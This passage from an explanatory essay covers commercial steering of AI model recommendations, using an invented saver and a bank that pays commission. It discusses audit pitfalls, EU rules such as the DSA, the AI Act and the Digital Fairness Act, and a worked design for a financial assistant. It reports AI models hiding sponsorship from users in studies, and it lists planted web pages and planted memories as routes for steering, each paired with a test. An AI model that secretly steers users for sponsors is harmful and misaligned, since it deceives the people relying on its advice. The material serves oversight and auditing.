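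The counting can go badly wrong. In one early run, Maier and colleagues gave the judging model the tested model's private reasoning as well as its reply. The reasoning contained the word "sponsoring", so the judging model marked the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. A provider could publish such a figure in good faith. Outsiders should therefore be able to read a sample of the replies, and should keep some test scenarios secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

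### Audits and the Digital Services Act

Outside auditors will soon have more information to work from in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reports that about 159.1 million people use the search function each month. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and could then face fines of up to 6% of its global revenue.

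Vermeulen and Lemoine set out OpenAI's new duties in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The company must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, undergo independent audits and publish an archive of its ads. Because the law names media pluralism as one of the risks, Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. Approved researchers can request internal data, and others have a right to whatever is publicly accessible in ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, is already using this right of access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

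The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and whether the law's strictest duties also cover chats without a web search is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, the rules could cover a recommendation of Bank B that comes from a web search but not one that comes from training.

Auditors can also be too lenient, especially since the DSA makes companies pay for their own audits. A regulator could test an auditor by having OpenAI prepare a private copy of the assistant with ten hidden biases towards particular products. If the auditor found only four, its failure to find biases in the public version would be weak evidence that there were none.

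### A duty of loyalty

An assistant could satisfy all these rules and still serve its sponsors as far as the rules allow. A duty of loyalty would require the company giving advice to put the user's interests ahead of its own and its sponsors'. Investment advisers in the United States already owe their clients such a duty. The DSA Observatory (2026) suggests a related rule for EU consumer law, under which a company would breach its duty of professional diligence by exploiting "digital asymmetry", roughly its advantage over consumers online.

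A single duty has the advantage that it would cover every kind of inside steering, including methods nobody has invented yet. It would not bind a stranger who plants web pages, though it might oblige a provider to take reasonable care against such pages. The main objection is that the duty is vague. A saver clearly benefits from a higher rate, but it is much harder to say which novel or newspaper serves a reader best, so a cautious company might stop giving recommendations at all.

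Telling the model to be loyal is not enough, as the flight-booking tests of GPT-5.1 showed. A better test is to change who pays the commission. If Bank B pays it today and Bank A pays it tomorrow, the same saver should get the same recommendation on both days.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Four conditions have to hold:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
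- These aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Secretly promoting Bank B could meet the first three conditions, but a loss of $50 a year probably isn't significant harm to one saver. The Act also mentions harm to groups, and a million savers would lose $50 million a year between them, but it's an open question whether small losses can be added up in this way. Promoting payday loans to somebody who can't pay the rent would come much closer to significant harm. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. The Act's preamble adds that ordinary, lawful advertising is not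 in itself harmful manipulation.

Banned practices carry the AI Act's highest fines, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Chatbot transparency rules also took effect on 2 August 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). They require companies to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, but knowing this doesn't tell people who paid for the AI's advice.

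EU consumer law can deal with smaller harms. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect their decisions, and it always treats undisclosed paid placement in product search results as unfair. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2* applies the directive to chatbots that search for products. A comparison assistant that was secretly paid to rank Bank B first would therefore probably break existing law, even without proof of significant harm.

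On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace that directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the regulation would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The DSA's similar rule covers only online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

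The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to approve the proposal, which would apply a year after entering into force. The Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal restricts only ads aimed at minors or using sensitive data. It may also be hard to tell whether a one-sided sentence in a chat counts as part of an "interface". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), by Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, lists AI agents among the areas where the proposal's level of protection needs closer study.

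The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's ban. The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices, which can include hiding a payment that would matter to a buyer. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff said people should know if an AI product is steering them towards something because of a commercial relationship. Bank B's secret commission is such a relationship, but the post is not a binding rule, and the agency's priorities have since changed.

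So far, authorities seem to have fined nobody for steering an assistant's users. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026 to evaluate AI models, restrict their availability and fine their providers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November were about safety incidents. Grok was already under investigation under the DSA when the Commission designated ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Uuk also summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. An investigation into steering would need that capacity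 too.

### Observe, assess, enable, empower

The Council of Europe's Guidance Note recommends a cycle of four actions to governments. One is to "observe" by setting up independent observatories that have permanent test environments and publish their findings. These observatories could repeat the same source audit every month, which journalists and charities can rarely afford to do. Because governments would probably fund the observatories, the note also recommends open appointments and financing that protects their independence.

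Under "assess", governments would require continuing studies of how AI systems affect human rights, with special ones at election time. The committee also wants assessors to examine safeguards before anyone adopts them, in case a measure meant to protect expression ends up restricting it.

"Enable" means giving people real alternatives. The committee suggests supporting independent media and research, making services work together, and considering publicly funded information services. Şimşek makes similar suggestions in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (2026), including possibly requiring AI interfaces to link to news sources. Links alone may not achieve much, though. Şimşek cites evidence that people are nearly twice as likely to follow source links when Google shows no AI Overview.

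To "empower" people, governments would teach them how AI works and give them remedies when it harms them. Education, like the extra sentence in the flight tests, mainly helps people who remember to use it. The remedies look more promising. Users could get an explanation and evidence of how the system worked, and regulators could suspend a product until its maker fixed it. Observation seems the most urgent of the four actions, because regulators can't suspend a product for steering that nobody has found.

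### Matching limits to routes

No limit covers every route, and some of the best-known ones cover only one or two.

| Route of steering | Limits most likely to help | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bias from training, whether the owner's or a state's | Bias tests, outside audits, a choice of independent assistants | Put the same questions to models with different owners and compare the sources and wording |
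| Instructions in a system prompt | Published prompts, a neutral table by default, a duty of loyalty | Change the sponsor and see whether the recommendation changes |
| Advertising | Separate systems, labels, a public archive of ads | Switch ads off for a random group and compare the answers |
| Licensing deals with publishers | Disclosure of the deals, researchers' access to data | Compare a partner's share of citations before and after the deal with a similar newspaper's |
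| Planted pages and propaganda | Source ratings, blocking known networks | Add pages about an invented product to a private copy of the search results and count the recommendations |
| Planted memories | Permission before saving, a list that users can read and erase | Click a harmless test link, then look for the stored line |
| Use of personal details | Limits on what memory and advertising systems may use | Run two accounts that differ in one remembered fact |

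### An assistant that recommends financial products

Suppose a comparison company runs an assistant that recommends savings accounts and loans, and some of the banks pay it commission. The company can't impose every limit, so it should start with the worst harm the assistant could do. A poor savings account costs the customer about $50 a year, whereas a payday loan can cost somebody short of money far more. The assistant should therefore not promote payday loans to anyone who mentions difficulty paying bills, and should point them to free debt advice. The company could test this by writing a few hundred messages from customers in difficulty, including some who only hint at it. It should also include ordinary questions about short-term loans, to check that the assistant still answers them factually.

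The next step is to withhold from the model any information about which banks pay commission. The company can handle commission in a separate system and give the model a database of accounts, including those at banks that pay nothing. Rates should come directly from the banks rather than from web pages, which removes most of the opportunity for planted reviews. The assistant would show a table of rates, terms and deposit protection before recommending anything, so customers wouldn't need to know to ask for one. It would also disclose any commission beside the recommendation, and its memory would store only customers' goals and circumstances.

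Ratings of news sources would add little here, because a site's record on news can't be used to judge a bank's interest rate. Publishing the prompt is easy and worth doing, but it wouldn't reveal a bias in the database.

To check the whole system, the company can invent 200 savers, work out the best account for each in advance, and ask the assistant for recommendations with and without a commission from Bank B. Suppose the assistant recommends Bank B to 38% of the savers with the commission and 30% without it. That would redirect 8 customers in every 100. If each redirected customer lost $50 a year, the total loss would be $4,000 a year for every 1,000 customers.

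With only 200 chats in each condition, however, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the eight-point difference could be due to chance. By the rule of thumb used for ads, detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,400 chats per condition, which software can run automatically. An outsider should choose the savers and keep some of them secret. The company should also repeat the test whenever its AI supplier changes the model, since an update could bring back a bias that the last test ruled out.
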